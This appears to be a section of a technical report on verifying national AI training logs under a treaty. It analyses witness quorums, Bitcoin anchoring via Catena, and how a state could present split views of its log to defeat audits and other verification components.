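Transparency.dev describes two attempts to build a public network of witnesses. Volunteers helped run the first, OmniWitness, which followed logs such as the Go programming language's checksum database. Keeping the list of logs and the software up to date proved difficult. The second uses 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines with open hardware and software that custodians can plug in and leave running. Separate custodians keep the devices, but a single team at Google, TrustFabric, operates them. Transparency.dev therefore counts all 15 as one "reputational unit" and wants more such units to join.

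Several organisations were running witnesses under the C2SP protocol by November 2026, mostly for testing. Google had one for development and one for staging (a rehearsal for regular service), and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs but had no launch date for a production version. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs" and says the witness's keys are ordinary software keys on an encrypted disk.

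Sigsum, a system for logging software signatures, already had production witnesses. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) presents Sigsum's first built-in policy for regular use, which has two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis run the witnesses, but all three have the same parent company. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Glasklar and Mullvad also run the two logs, so anyone who controlled the parent company could in principle sign two conflicting histories of the same log and have every witness cosign both.

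A treaty could adopt the protocol and the software, but it could not rely on these witnesses, because most have no guaranteed level of service and few organisations back them.

### How many cosignatures are enough

Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and every reader requires k cosignatures. The dishonest witnesses can sign both branches of a forked log or refuse to sign anything.

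To split the log, the state needs k cosignatures on each branch. Two groups of k witnesses out of n must have at least 2k − n members in common. With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, for example, the two groups fill fourteen places, so at least four witnesses belong to both. If more than f witnesses belong to both groups, one of them is honest and would have had to sign two conflicting tree heads. A split is therefore impossible if

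```
2k − n > f
```

If this condition fails, the state can succeed by sending one branch to half of the honest witnesses and the other to the rest, while the dishonest witnesses sign both.

The dishonest witnesses could also stall the log by refusing to sign. The remaining n − f must be enough for a quorum:

```
k ≤ n − f
```

The first condition gives 2k > n + f and the second gives 2k ≤ 2n − 2f. Both can hold only if n + f < 2n − 2f, which simplifies to

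```
n > 3f
```

If n is greater than 3f, a quorum of n − f satisfies both conditions. Syta and colleagues cite the same limit from earlier research on agreement between unreliable computers. They point out that with more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 of them acting together could not split a log.

Möller, writing on Sigsum's mailing list, worked out the smallest quorum that can withstand both attacks when the number of dishonest witnesses is as large as the log can do without, which is n − k. The formula is k = 1 + ⌊2n/3⌋:

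| Witnesses (n) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quorum (k) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Dishonest witnesses withstood (n − k) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With three witnesses or fewer, all of them have to sign, so a single refusal stalls the log.

Möller warns against smaller quorums, using the example of five out of eight. With k = 5 and n = 8, 2k − n is 2, so a split requires at least two dishonest witnesses. Those two cosign both branches, and the state shows each branch to a different three of the six honest witnesses, so both branches get five cosignatures.

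Requiring only a bare majority of witnesses leaves no margin for a compromised one. Dahlberg (2025) suggested that Sigsum's users require 8 of the 15 ArmoredWitness devices. Möller replied that an attacker who controlled the log and one device could show one branch to seven honest devices and the other branch to the remaining seven, then have the compromised device sign both. Möller still thought the policy was a reasonable start, because the easiest attack would probably be a malicious software update, which could take over all 15 devices as easily as one. Dahlberg added that the policy was meant for ordinary users and that monitors should behave differently.

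Valsorda's directory requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses. With k = 2 and n = 3, 2k − n is 1, so a dishonest log needs only one dishonest witness to show a split view. Valsorda writes that readers are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, which overstates the protection. Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, runs both the directory and one of the witnesses. If it turned dishonest, it could send one history to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, and cosign both itself.

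Honest witnesses also go offline. Meiklejohn and colleagues calculate that when almost a third of the witnesses are dishonest, every honest one has to be available all the time, which they consider unrealistic. To withstand f dishonest witnesses while s honest ones are offline, a log needs n witnesses, where n > 3f + 2s. With three dishonest witnesses and one honest witness offline, the log needs at least twelve witnesses, and the quorum for twelve is eight. Short outages would matter less for a training log with weekly tree heads, because the state could ask again the next day.

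### Seats in a treaty

Applying this arithmetic to an AI agreement is an inference. Negotiators might give three seats to the inspected state and its allies, three to its rivals and three to neutral countries. This looks balanced, but nine is not more than three times three, so a bloc of three that acts together can always do harm:

| Seats | Quorum | Most cosignatures on two branches | Can a bloc of three split the log? | Can it stall the log? |
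|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 and 6 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 7 | 6 and 6 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 6 | 6 and 7 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 7 | 6 and 7 | No | No |
| 10 | 8 | 6 and 7 | No | Yes |

With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, the state can get seven cosignatures for one branch but only six for the other. The seven witnesses outside the bloc are also just enough to keep the log running if the bloc refuses to sign.

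If negotiators could not agree on a tenth seat, a quorum of seven out of nine would be safer than six. Everyone notices a stalled log and can see whose cosignatures are missing, whereas a split log looks normal to every reader. But the state's allies could stall the log deliberately by withholding their cosignatures when an awkward entry was due, and the state could blame the witnesses for the delay. Its rivals could withhold theirs to make it look as if the state had stopped reporting. So the agreement would need a fallback, such as having the parties compare tree heads directly whenever a quorum failed to sign by the deadline.

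With ten witnesses, the state could get the seven cosignatures it needs on both branches by bribing one neutral witness to join its bloc of three. Withstanding a bloc of four requires thirteen witnesses and a quorum of nine.

An easier improvement is to bar a state from witnessing its own log. This leaves nine of the ten seats and reduces the state's bloc from three to two, so a quorum of six or seven is safe from both attacks. Removing a witness that would certainly side with the state always helps, because n falls by one while 3f falls by three.

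The number of witnesses matters less than how many separate actors control them. If all ten witnesses ran software from the same supplier, anyone who could tamper with its updates might control all ten. The parties could reduce this risk by using at least two independently written programs and keeping the servers outside the inspected state. They would also have to check who owns and funds each witness, which is easy to overlook, as Sigsum's example shows.

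### Readers who rely on different witnesses

A government may prefer to trust its own witness over foreign ones. Suppose ten parties each run a witness, and each party accepts any tree head that its own witness has cosigned. The state sends R to the first party's witness and R′ to the second party's. Both honest witnesses sign, because each has seen only one branch. The parties are no better protected than if they had no witnesses, since each witness repeats a check that its government could have made itself.

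Two readers are safe from a split only if every quorum one might accept shares an honest witness with every quorum the other might accept. Partly overlapping witness lists do not guarantee this. If one reader accepts any three of witnesses A, B, C and D, and the other accepts any three of C, D, E and F, the state can get A, B and C to sign one branch and D, E and F to sign the other.

Readers can share a list and still require different numbers of cosignatures. If one requires k₁ and another k₂, the condition becomes k₁ + k₂ − n > f. Valsorda notes that if ordinary users accept three cosignatures out of ten, monitors need at least eight. With eight, the two sets are guaranteed to share only one witness, so this works only if no witness is dishonest. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not yet specify how monitors would obtain the extra cosignatures.

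A distrustful government can safely require its own witness's cosignature as well, for instance by accepting only tree heads with seven of the ten cosignatures, including that one. Meiklejohn and colleagues expect that Chrome might similarly insist on a witness run by Google. If a required witness goes offline, only the party that insisted on it has to wait.

### Committees drawn by lot

If a log relies on ten known witnesses, an attacker knows whom to bribe or hack. *Consistency-or-Die* (Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to small fixed committees in messaging services and proposes drawing a new committee from all users each time. The service first distributes its current record. Each user's device then combines a shared random number with a secret key, using a function whose result others can verify but not predict. If the result falls below a set threshold, that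 user is on the committee and signs the record they received. Nobody else knows who the members are until they sign, so an attacker cannot target them in advance.

Users who don't find enough matching signatures permanently stop using the system. The method works if there are fewer than half as many malicious users as honest ones, which is the same limit as n > 3f among active users. For a billion users, a fifth of them inactive, the required quorum ranges from 329 to 41,816 signatures, depending on how many users are malicious and the acceptable chance of failure. Brorsson and colleagues estimate that a phone takes about 80 seconds to verify the largest quorum.

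Selecting witnesses at random helps little when a treaty has only ten. Suppose three of the ten are dishonest, and the parties draw four at random and require three cosignatures. The state can split the log if at least two of the four are dishonest, which happens in a third of all draws. If all ten take part and seven must cosign, the state cannot split the log with only three dishonest witnesses.

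A treaty could draw its committees from thousands of volunteers instead, but the design assumes that each user has only one registered key, and a state could try to break that assumption by registering thousands of false volunteers. The rule that a reader must leave for good after a failed check would also be dangerous, because the state could remove an inspector by blocking a few messages.

### Counters in trusted hardware

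A small piece of trusted hardware could stop the operator from signing two histories. In *Attested Append-Only Memory* (2007), Chun, Maniatis and colleagues proposed such a component for groups of computers that must agree even if some of them send false information. They wanted to overcome the rule that such groups can tolerate at most a third of their members being faulty. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* credits them with the term "equivocation". In *TrInc* (2009), Levin, Douceur and colleagues reduced the component to little more than a signing key and a counter that never goes down.

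For a training log, the chip would sign each tree head together with a counter value that it never reuses, so only one tree head could have number 57. The state could still give number 57 to one inspector and number 58, with a different history, to another. Inspectors would therefore have to insist on seeing every number in the series. An inspector who received number 59 after number 57 would ask for number 58 and discover the second history.

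The same chips could go into the witnesses' machines. A dishonest witness could then refuse to sign but could not sign two branches, so any two quorums would need to share only one member, even a dishonest one. The condition n > 3f would become n > 2f, and seven witnesses with a quorum of four could tolerate three colluding witnesses.

All of this depends on the chip, and rival states have good reasons to distrust each other's chips. The country that makes the chip could keep a copy of the key or build in a way to reset the counter, and the country that houses it could extract the key in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand such attacks, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed their network device so that it doesn't need a processor both sides trust. A state that extracted the key could again sign two different histories,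 and nobody could tell from the signatures.

The risk is smaller if the chips only supplement the witnesses. With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, three colluding witnesses could not split the log even if every chip failed. While the chips worked, even four could not split it.

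## Publishing tree heads in a public ledger

Witnesses and counter chips protect a log only if rival states can agree on which ones to trust. The state being inspected could instead publish each tree head in a medium it cannot alter and every inspecting party can check, such as a public blockchain or a foreign newspaper. Engineers developed this technique, called anchoring, for software and digital money, so the claim that it could work for a treaty is an inference. Anchoring does not by itself prevent a split view, because the state could anchor two conflicting tree heads.

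### From a tree head to a block

Bitcoin, a digital currency, records all its payments in a list that anyone can download. About every ten minutes, one of many competing computers called miners adds a block of new transactions. Each block has an 80-byte header containing the Merkle root of its transactions and the hash of the previous header, so changing an old transaction would change every later header. To add a block, a miner has to compute a vast number of hashes, and users follow the chain with the most work. To replace an old block, an attacker would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, and then overtake the other miners.

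Anchoring a tree head takes four steps:

1. The state hashes the tree head and puts the 32-byte result in the data field of a Bitcoin transaction.
2. It pays a small fee, and a miner includes the transaction in a block.
3. The state gives the inspector the tree head, the transaction, and an inclusion proof for the transaction in that block.
4. The inspector hashes the tree head, finds the result in the transaction, follows the proof up to the root in the header, and checks that the header belongs to the chain with the most work.

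The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd demonstrates such a proof for the text "Hello World!" in the 2016 announcement of OpenTimestamps, a free timestamping service. The proof needs eleven hashes to connect the transaction to the header of block 358,391, which dates from 28 May 2015.

OpenTimestamps saves fees by combining hashes from many users in a hash tree and anchoring only the root, so 10,000 files need only one Bitcoin transaction. Users get a provisional receipt in about a second and a full proof within a few hours. The service's computers can go offline but cannot forge a timestamp, because every full proof ends in a Bitcoin header. Todd estimates that the time in a header is very likely accurate to within two or three hours. Dozens of companies use the service, according to slides from SFSCON (2025), a free-software conference.

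Anchoring predates Bitcoin. In 1995, Surety, a timestamping company, began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*. A treaty could use the same method, since a 64-digit hash fits on a line or two and no state could recall every copy of a foreign newspaper. The state's own official gazette would offer less protection, because the state could print an altered copy for one embassy.

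A website is weaker still, because its owner can send each visitor a different page. In an essay on cryptographic commitments, Todd suggests using a busy front page, where singling out readers is harder. But readers would have to fetch the page anonymously, and Todd warns that they can't easily be sure of their anonymity.

### Two anchors for two inspectors

A timestamp proves that data existed before a certain time. Todd (2014), in *Setting the record straight on Proof-of-Publication*, calls it the weaker predecessor of a proof that data was published. Todd (2017), in the slides for *Building On Bitcoin*, lists uniqueness, meaning that only one value exists for a given key, as a separate guarantee.

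Inspectors need uniqueness to rule out a split view. In the opening example, the state could anchor the tree heads for R and R′ in two transactions and give each inspector the proof for one of them. Both proofs would be valid. If the state used OpenTimestamps, both could lead to the same transaction. Todd gives a similar example in which someone who foresaw a dispute over an online chat could timestamp two conflicting records of it and later produce the more convenient one.

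Timestamps prevent the state from inventing a second history afterwards. A party that joins the agreement in its fifth year can demand a timestamp from the right week for every past tree head. The state can then deceive that party with a false history only if it began anchoring that history in the first year. It could anchor hundreds of spare histories at almost no cost, but it would have to guess years ahead what the new party would know about the state's training runs.

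Designs for verifying training do not always distinguish between preventing changes to commitments and preventing conflicting commitments. *OVIG* assumes that nobody can alter commitments recorded on a blockchain, but this does not stop someone from recording two that conflict.

Todd calls a split view "consensus fraud" and gives the example of a currency exchange that owes five customers 79 bitcoins and has lost 30 of them. The exchange shows Alice a list with her correct balance of 10 bitcoins but with Wendy's balance cut from 33 to 18. It shows Wendy a list with her correct 33 but with Alice's balance cut to 3. Both lists add up to the 49 bitcoins that the exchange can prove it still has. As with the two sites and one cap, each reader can check only one line, and no single list would satisfy everyone. The exchange could timestamp both lists on the same day.

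### Catena

*Catena* (Tomescu and Devadas, 2017) solves this problem with Bitcoin's rule against spending the same coins twice. A Bitcoin transaction sends coins to one or more outputs, and miners reject any later transaction that tries to spend an output that has already been spent.

In Catena, each anchor is a transaction with two outputs. One holds the hash and can never be spent. The other, the continuation output, returns the remaining coins to the log operator, who must spend that output to create the next anchor. The first transaction in the series, called the genesis transaction, identifies the log.

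```
genesis  →  A1  →  A2  →  A3  →  A4    hash of the tree head with root R
                              ↛  A4′   hash of the tree head with root R′
```

A4 and A4′ would both have to spend A3's continuation output, so the blockchain can contain only one of them. An inspector who finds A4 there does not have to search for A4′ to know that it is absent.

For each anchor, the inspector checks that:

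- the transaction has the right format, with a single continuation output;
- an inclusion proof connects it to a block;
- its first input spends the previous anchor's continuation output;
- the operator's key signed it;
- the chain has grown by enough blocks since then, with six as the recommended minimum.

If an inspector skipped the third check, the state could carry out the original attack by paying for two unconnected anchors with other coins.

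The inspector must also require the anchor to contain the hash of the tree head itself. OpenTimestamps users accept the root of a larger tree instead, which makes timestamps almost free. If inspectors did the same, the state could put both R and R′ in one tree and prove the inclusion of a different one to each inspector, which would defeat Catena. Todd, who independently proposed a similar chain of "single-use seals", also warns that a seal must not permit two valid proofs for different messages.

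Catena does not check whether one tree head extends another. If the state anchored R in A4 and then R5′ in A5, miners would accept both. The inspectors would still need a consistency proof, but they would all ask for the same one and all see the state fail to provide it.

A party that joins late can follow the anchors back to the genesis transaction, so the state cannot show that party a newly invented history. This works only if every party has the same genesis transaction, so the treaty, or each separate agreement, should name that transaction along with the log and the log's key.

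Someone who steals the operator's key can add false anchors or end the log by spending the continuation output on something else. They cannot create a second version of an existing anchor. Todd was confident enough of this to offer readers the wallet from the essay's example.

Anchoring tree heads in Bitcoin requires small fees and little data. In November 2016, Tomescu and Devadas estimated a fee of 16,450 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per anchor, then worth 12 US cents. At $100,000 per bitcoin, the same fee would be about $16, or $855 a year for weekly anchors. An inspector needs about 600 bytes per anchor, or about 310 kilobytes for ten years of weekly anchors, plus all of Bitcoin's block headers. The headers took up 35 megabytes in 2016 and would take up about 77 megabytes at the chain's August 2026 length.

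### Reading the whole chain

Inspectors could also prevent a secret split without linking the anchors. The agreement would register one key for the log, and each party would search the entire blockchain for anchors signed with it. Everyone could then see two conflicting anchors, and inspectors would ignore any anchor signed with another key.

Keybase, a directory of encryption keys, used a rule of this kind and published an anchor every six hours. Tomescu and Devadas object that the reader has to download every transaction. In November 2016 the full chain was almost 90 gigabytes and growing by 52 gigabytes a year. At that rate it would now exceed 600 gigabytes. Readers can instead ask other computers on the network to filter the transactions, but those computers might leave out a conflicting anchor.

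Brorsson and colleagues raise the same objection to blockchains in general. They consider it unrealistic to expect every user of a messaging app to follow a full blockchain, and they note that no existing log of messaging keys relies on one. Fasllija adds that blockchains can be slow and can handle only limited traffic.

These objections matter much less for a treaty. A government can easily store 600 gigabytes, and a log with weekly tree heads needs little capacity. Each government could follow the full chain at home while its inspectors in the field used Catena's shorter proofs. It could also search the chain to find anchors that the inspected state had withheld from an inspector. Catena alone does not prevent the state from withholding new anchors to keep an inspector's copy out of date, so the agreement should set a date by which each anchor must appear.

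The same rule applies to a newspaper if the agreement allows only one notice per issue, under a fixed heading. A reader needs the whole issue, not just a clipping, to check that there is no second notice.

### Cutting an inspector off from the real chain

Tomescu and Devadas assume that the log operator cannot work with large miners and that readers receive the latest block headers. Neither assumption is safe when the operator is a state, because it may have miners on its territory and it runs the networks that visiting inspectors use.

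Such a state could block an inspector's access to new blocks and secretly mine a side chain that contains A4′. With a share q of Bitcoin's total mining power, it would need about 60/q minutes to mine the recommended six blocks:

| State's share of mining power | Time to mine six blocks | Blocks normally expected in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 hours | 600 |
| 10% | 10 hours | 60 |
| 30% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 |

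An inspector with a reliable clock would notice that blocks were arriving too slowly. Even in the last case, Bitcoin would normally produce six or fewer blocks in only about one in 4,000 such periods. A state that mined six blocks in secret would give up the standard reward of 3.125 bitcoins per block. At $100,000 per bitcoin, the total would be less than $2 million, which would not deter a state.

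The deception would also be hard to sustain. After the inspector accepted A4′, the state would have to keep extending the side chain and hiding the real one. An inspector who later checked the anchor at home would find A4 instead of A4′. Inspectors should therefore treat a check made inside the host country as provisional, or ask their embassy for the hash of a recent block.

A state with more than half of the mining power could replace A4 with A4′ on the public chain, but everyone following the chain would see the old blocks disappear. Catena's clients also remember the last 100 anchors, so they would notice if the contents of one changed. A majority of miners could more easily stop new anchors from appearing. The inspected state or a rival could exploit this delay, just as it could if witnesses refused to sign. Todd suggests disguising each anchor until it is in a block, so that miners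 don't know which transaction to exclude.

### When the blockchain itself splits

Bitcoin's chain sometimes forks by accident when two miners find a block at almost the same time. These forks usually discard only one or two blocks, which is why users wait for six blocks. Tomescu and Devadas list three longer forks, in 2010, 2013 and 2015. During the 2013 fork, someone spent the same coins twice at an exchange, then returned the money.

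A dispute over Bitcoin's rules can split the chain for longer. BIP-110 proposed temporarily limiting non-financial data in transactions, the kind of data an anchor contains. Its rules took effect for its supporters on 8 August 2026, but nearly all miners produced blocks that broke them. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr calls those blocks invalid and the majority's action an attempted "hostile hard fork". The supporters' chain stalled, and they later adopted a different mining method. Each side could therefore claim its chain was the real Bitcoin.

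An output created before such a split exists on both chains, so the state could spend A3's continuation output on A4 in one chain and on A4′ in the other, then direct each inspector to a different chain. According to *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* (Faridi, 2026), the split lacked replay protection, which would have made transactions from one chain invalid on the other. Without it, anyone could copy A4 to the second chain, which could help the inspectors, but the state might get A4′ into a block there first. An agreement should therefore specify which version of Bitcoin's rules counts and have inspectors stop accepting new anchors during a dispute.

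In a proof-of-stake blockchain, validators who have deposited coins approve the blocks, so a state would need to control coins instead of mining machines. Ethereum was planning to switch to proof of stake when Tomescu and Devadas wrote. They preferred Bitcoin partly because, under proof of stake, a reader who had been offline too long might need to get the current list of validators from someone else. An inspector who reads the log only a few times a year could have this problem.

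### What the whole world can see

The only outsiders who need to see a tree head are witnesses and inspectors, but anyone can see an anchor. The hash hides the log's size and root, since an outsider can't guess the root, but the publication time is permanently public. If the state anchored a tree head after every new entry, foreign companies and intelligence services could count its training runs and see when it logged them. They could then compare those dates with chip deliveries or model releases.

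Anchoring on a fixed schedule avoids this. The state would publish one anchor a week whether or not the log had grown, so outsiders would learn only that it was keeping to the schedule.

### Miners or witnesses

Witnesses can cosign a tree head within seconds, whereas an inspector using Catena has to wait about an hour for six blocks. The wait would hardly matter for a training log, because in one hour the 100,000-chip centre in the earlier example could perform 1.4×10²³ operations, about 0.14% of the quarterly cap.

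Anchors probably also cost less to run than witnesses, because the fees are small and somebody else already maintains the blockchain. Witnesses need secure servers and organisations willing to run them for decades.

The bigger difference is whom the parties must trust. Negotiators can choose, inspect and replace witnesses, but Brorsson and colleagues think a state could realistically corrupt most or all of a fixed committee, even one of about fifty. They contrast this with blockchains, whose security rests on a very large number of participants. However, having many individual miners offers little protection if a few companies control most of the mining power. Miners also have no obligations under the treaty, and the parties could not replace them.

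Cosigning and anchoring fail under different conditions, so an agreement could use both. Inspectors would accept a tree head once enough witnesses had cosigned it, and their governments would check its anchor from home. If enough witnesses colluded to cosign two conflicting tree heads, only one could appear at the right place in the Catena chain, so the government whose inspectors had accepted the other would discover the deception the same day.

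## Combining the log with other verification components

Witnesses and anchors can ensure that all inspecting parties hold the same training log, but its entries may still be false. Other components are needed to check them, such as network taps, signed reports from chips, proofs of training, random audits and counts of chips. Baker and colleagues propose several such layers, largely independent, so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. But if the inspecting parties check every component's findings against the log, all the layers depend on it, and a split view can defeat two components even when both work perfectly.

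### Two sound checks on two different logs

Suppose two parties together inspect a data centre with 100,000 chips, which has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Party A checks whether the hours in the log add up to the total estimated from power-meter readings. Party B re-runs random entries to check whether they are genuine. Baker and colleagues describe these two checks as parts of a single layer, since each covers what the other misses.

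The state has spent 20 million chip-hours on a secret training run, about 2.9×10²⁵ operations at the rate used in earlier examples. It shows each party a different log:

| | Party A's log | Party B's log |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine entries | 52 million hours | 52 million hours |
| Invented inference entries | 20 million hours | None |
| Check | Do the hours add up to 72 million? | Do random entries reproduce? |
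| Result | Pass | Pass |

No single log would pass both checks. If it included the invented entries, each challenge (weighted by chip-hours) would have a 28% chance of hitting one, and ten challenges would expose the state with 96% probability. If it left them out, 20 million hours would be missing. But when the parties combine their findings, they conclude that every hour is accounted for and every entry is genuine, even though the first claim is true only of A's log and the second only of B's. They would have noticed that their logs differed if each had recorded the hash of its tree head next to its result.

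### What each component's findings refer to

Most of these components were not designed with a national training log in mind, so the claims here about how a split view would affect them are inferences.

Network taps produce hashes that do not refer to any tree head. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a split view cannot change hashes that an inspecting party already holds, but the state can explain those hashes differently to two parties. The state can also invent hashes for a site where a party has no fibre of its own, unless the taps sign their hashes.

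In hardware attestation, chips sign certificates for their workloads, but these certificates do not refer to a tree head. The state can therefore include a genuine certificate in one branch of the log and omit it from the other. The counter that Baker and colleagues propose would reveal the omission, but only to a party that can query that chip.

Attestation does not rule out split views. A state might offer to run its log software on a chip that attests to which program is running. This would show that the program follows the log's rules, but not that only one copy is running. The state could start the program twice, feed each copy different entries, and give both inspecting parties a genuine attestation.

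A zero-knowledge proof of training is valid only for certain public data. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, these data all concern a single run, and the cumulative count of operations used to enforce a limit does not include other runs.

Suppose a state is limited to 1.0×10²⁶ operations per quarter and trains four models in one quarter, using 0.4×10²⁶ operations for each. It shows one inspecting party a log of the first two runs and the other party a log of the last two. Each party receives valid proofs for every run it knows about and calculates a total of 0.8×10²⁶, which is under the cap. The state has used 1.6×10²⁶ operations, though neither log contains a false entry.

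Re-execution has a similar weakness. Under *OVIG*, a committee re-runs random stretches of training and compares its gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) with those from the developer's results. The comparison allows for the small differences that different types of chip produce. The committed end of one stretch is also the start of the next, so a false stretch has to fit its neighbours. However, this applies only to stretches under the same root, so two committees working from different roots could each check half of a run without noticing that the halves do not fit together.

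*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running workloads in an isolated facility, on at least three independently built systems. The machine that does the heavy computing would not receive the claimed result, so it could not copy that result. These precautions help ensure that the facility correctly checks whatever hashes an inspector enters. If two inspectors enter hashes from different branches of the log, the facility can correctly confirm both.

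Chip accounting compares a physical total with the sum of the entries under a tree head. Each physical count is made at one place on one date, so the total can disagree with the log even if the log is honest. Suppose one party counts the chips at North on 1 March and another counts those at South on 1 April. If the state moves 20,000 chips from South to North in between, neither party counts them. The parties should therefore count chips by serial number, on the same day, and compare the result with the same tree head.

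### Random challenges and several histories

Checking every record would cost too much, so most designs rely on random samples. The formula from the two-site example gives the chance that k challenges find at least one false record when a fraction p of the records is false:

```
P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% probability. The same number of challenges works whether the log has a million records or a billion. If every record stands for the same amount of computing, 0.1% of a quarter's work at the 100,000-chip centre is about 3×10²³ operations, or 0.3% of the example's cap.

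The formula assumes that the state fixed the records before anyone chose the sample. If the auditor reveals the sample before receiving a tree head, the state can reduce the chance of detection to zero. It needs 3,200 genuine records for the challenged positions, and 99.9% of its records are genuine, so it can move the false ones elsewhere, build a new tree and sign the root.

No auditor would allow this on purpose, but it could happen by accident. Two auditors might agree to derive their samples from the same secret seed. If one reveals the seed before the other has received a tree head, the state can build a special branch for the second auditor.

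A state that had no time to build a new tree could prepare several in advance, each with the false records in different places. Any one branch has a 4% chance of surviving 3,200 challenges. If the state can choose among m independently prepared branches after learning the sample, the auditor succeeds only if the sample hits a false record in every one:

```
P(detection) = ( 1 − (1 − p)^k )^m
```

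| Branches prepared (m) | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 96% | 66% | 13% | 1.6% |

The state can offset a larger sample by preparing more branches. With 6,400 challenges, the chance of detection against 100 branches rises to 85%, but it falls to 4% if the state prepares 2,000.

The state doesn't need to learn the sample at all if it knows where each auditor can look. Suppose two auditors can each open a different half of the log, perhaps because each has access to one site. Write p₁ and p₂ for the false fractions in the two halves and p for their average. If each auditor makes k challenges, the chance that both find nothing is

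```
one shared log:   (1 − p₁)^k × (1 − p₂)^k  ≤  (1 − p)^(2k)
split view:       (1 − 0)^k  × (1 − 0)^k   =  1
```

The first line holds because, for a given average fraction of false records, the product is largest when both halves contain the same fraction. With a shared log, two auditors who each make 1,600 challenges in one half therefore do at least as well as one auditor who makes 3,200 across the whole log. With a split view, the state gives each auditor a branch in which all the false records are in the other half, so neither auditor finds one, however many challenges they make.

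Tap hashes prevent much of this if the inspecting party received them directly. The auditor draws the sample from its own list of hashes, and the state must produce data that match them. The state therefore cannot move a false record to another position or prepare a second list. For traffic on that cable, the original formula holds regardless of which tree head the state has signed.

The hashes of the traffic do not commit the state to an explanation of it. The state could therefore wait for a challenge and then choose whichever description best fits the data. To prevent this, the state should log a hash of its explanation before the auditor draws the sample. The traffic hashes also cover only the cables that the party has tapped.

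### Freeze the log before drawing the sample

An audit can rule out these tricks if the parties take the steps in the right order:

1. The state stops at a fixed log size, n, and signs the tree head.
2. A quorum of witnesses cosigns it, and every auditor checks that it has the same hash and size.
3. The parties draw a random seed that nobody could have known earlier.
4. Each auditor derives its challenges from the seed, choosing only among the n entries.
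5. The state answers by a deadline, and every answer includes the tree head's hash and size.

The second step must come before the third because the state is not committed to a tree head that it has signed but shown to nobody. It could sign two, wait for the seed, and then submit the more convenient one to the witnesses.

*OVIG* derives its seed from the developer's commitments and a random value that becomes available only after the developer has posted them. For a training log, the equivalent would be

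```
seed = H( "AUDIT" ‖ tree head ‖ r )
```

where r is the later random value. Including the tree head gives each history its own sample. Leaving out r would be a serious mistake, because the state could then calculate the seed before signing. It could alter a harmless entry, calculate the new seed, and repeat this until the sample missed every false record. With 3,200 challenges and 0.1% false records, that would take about 25 attempts on average. With 20,000 challenges it would take about 500 million, which a state could still manage.

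The random value could come from a later blockchain block or a public randomness service, as *OVIG* suggests. It could also come from a secret seed that the auditor committed to earlier, as in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Rival states might prefer the coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use inside their tap. Each side commits to its own random number and then reveals it, and the device combines the two numbers bit by bit. Neither side can control the result as long as both reveal their numbers.

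The side that reveals last can calculate the result before revealing, and might then refuse to continue. The agreement therefore has to count a refusal by the state as a failed audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise treat a missing or late answer as non-compliance, and do not allow a new sample, in a version of their protocol designed for audits during training. If the auditor drew a new sample whenever the state claimed to have lost a record, each draw would give the state another 4% chance, as an extra branch would.

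Several auditors can use the same seed and still get different samples if each combines it with their own name. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly use separate labels to choose training steps, layers and individual values independently.

Each component's result should contain the hash and size of the cosigned tree head, together with the information that links the component to the log:

| Component | What else the signed result should contain |
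|---|---|
| Network tap | A root over the tap's hashes for the period, and the hash of the state's explanation |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's counter and the inspector's random number |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The total operations of all runs under that tree head |
| Re-execution | The positions of the challenged entries and the outcome for each |
| Chip accounting | The chips' serial numbers and the date of the count |

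For attestation, the inspector could hash the tree head together with a random number and send the result to the chip as its challenge. The signed answer would show that the chip gave this counter value after the state had committed to that tree head. For zero-knowledge proofs, the running total would have to cover the whole log instead of one run, unless the totals for each run are public and the parties can add them up themselves.

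An inspecting party would reject any result that referred to a different tree head. If dishonest witnesses had cosigned two tree heads, the parties would discover this when they combined their results, because the hashes would differ.

### Two auditors and one terminal anchor

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the same order for a single training run, where the auditor signs the terminal anchor before revealing the seed. They call this order "load-bearing". Their design has only one auditor, so extending the order to two auditors is an inference.

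Suppose auditors A and B have separate secret seeds, and the state gives them different chains for the same run. In each chain, 1% of the steps are false. If each auditor checks 1,000 random steps, its chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3×10⁻⁵. The state escapes detection only if both auditors miss them, which has a probability of about 1.9×10⁻⁹, the same as if both had sampled a single chain independently. Using two chains does not make the false steps harder to find, as long as each auditor can challenge any step and keeps its seed secret until it has signed.

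The protection disappears if the auditors share a seed and A reveals it before B has signed. The state can then finish B's chain so that all the false steps fall outside the sample, even though both auditors exactly followed the single-auditor procedure.

Separate seeds would not help if the state divided one large run between the auditors. Suppose an agreement limits runs to 50,000 steps and the state wants 100,000. It trains the first half at a site that A monitors, then moves the half-trained model to a site that B monitors and presents it as the start of a new run.

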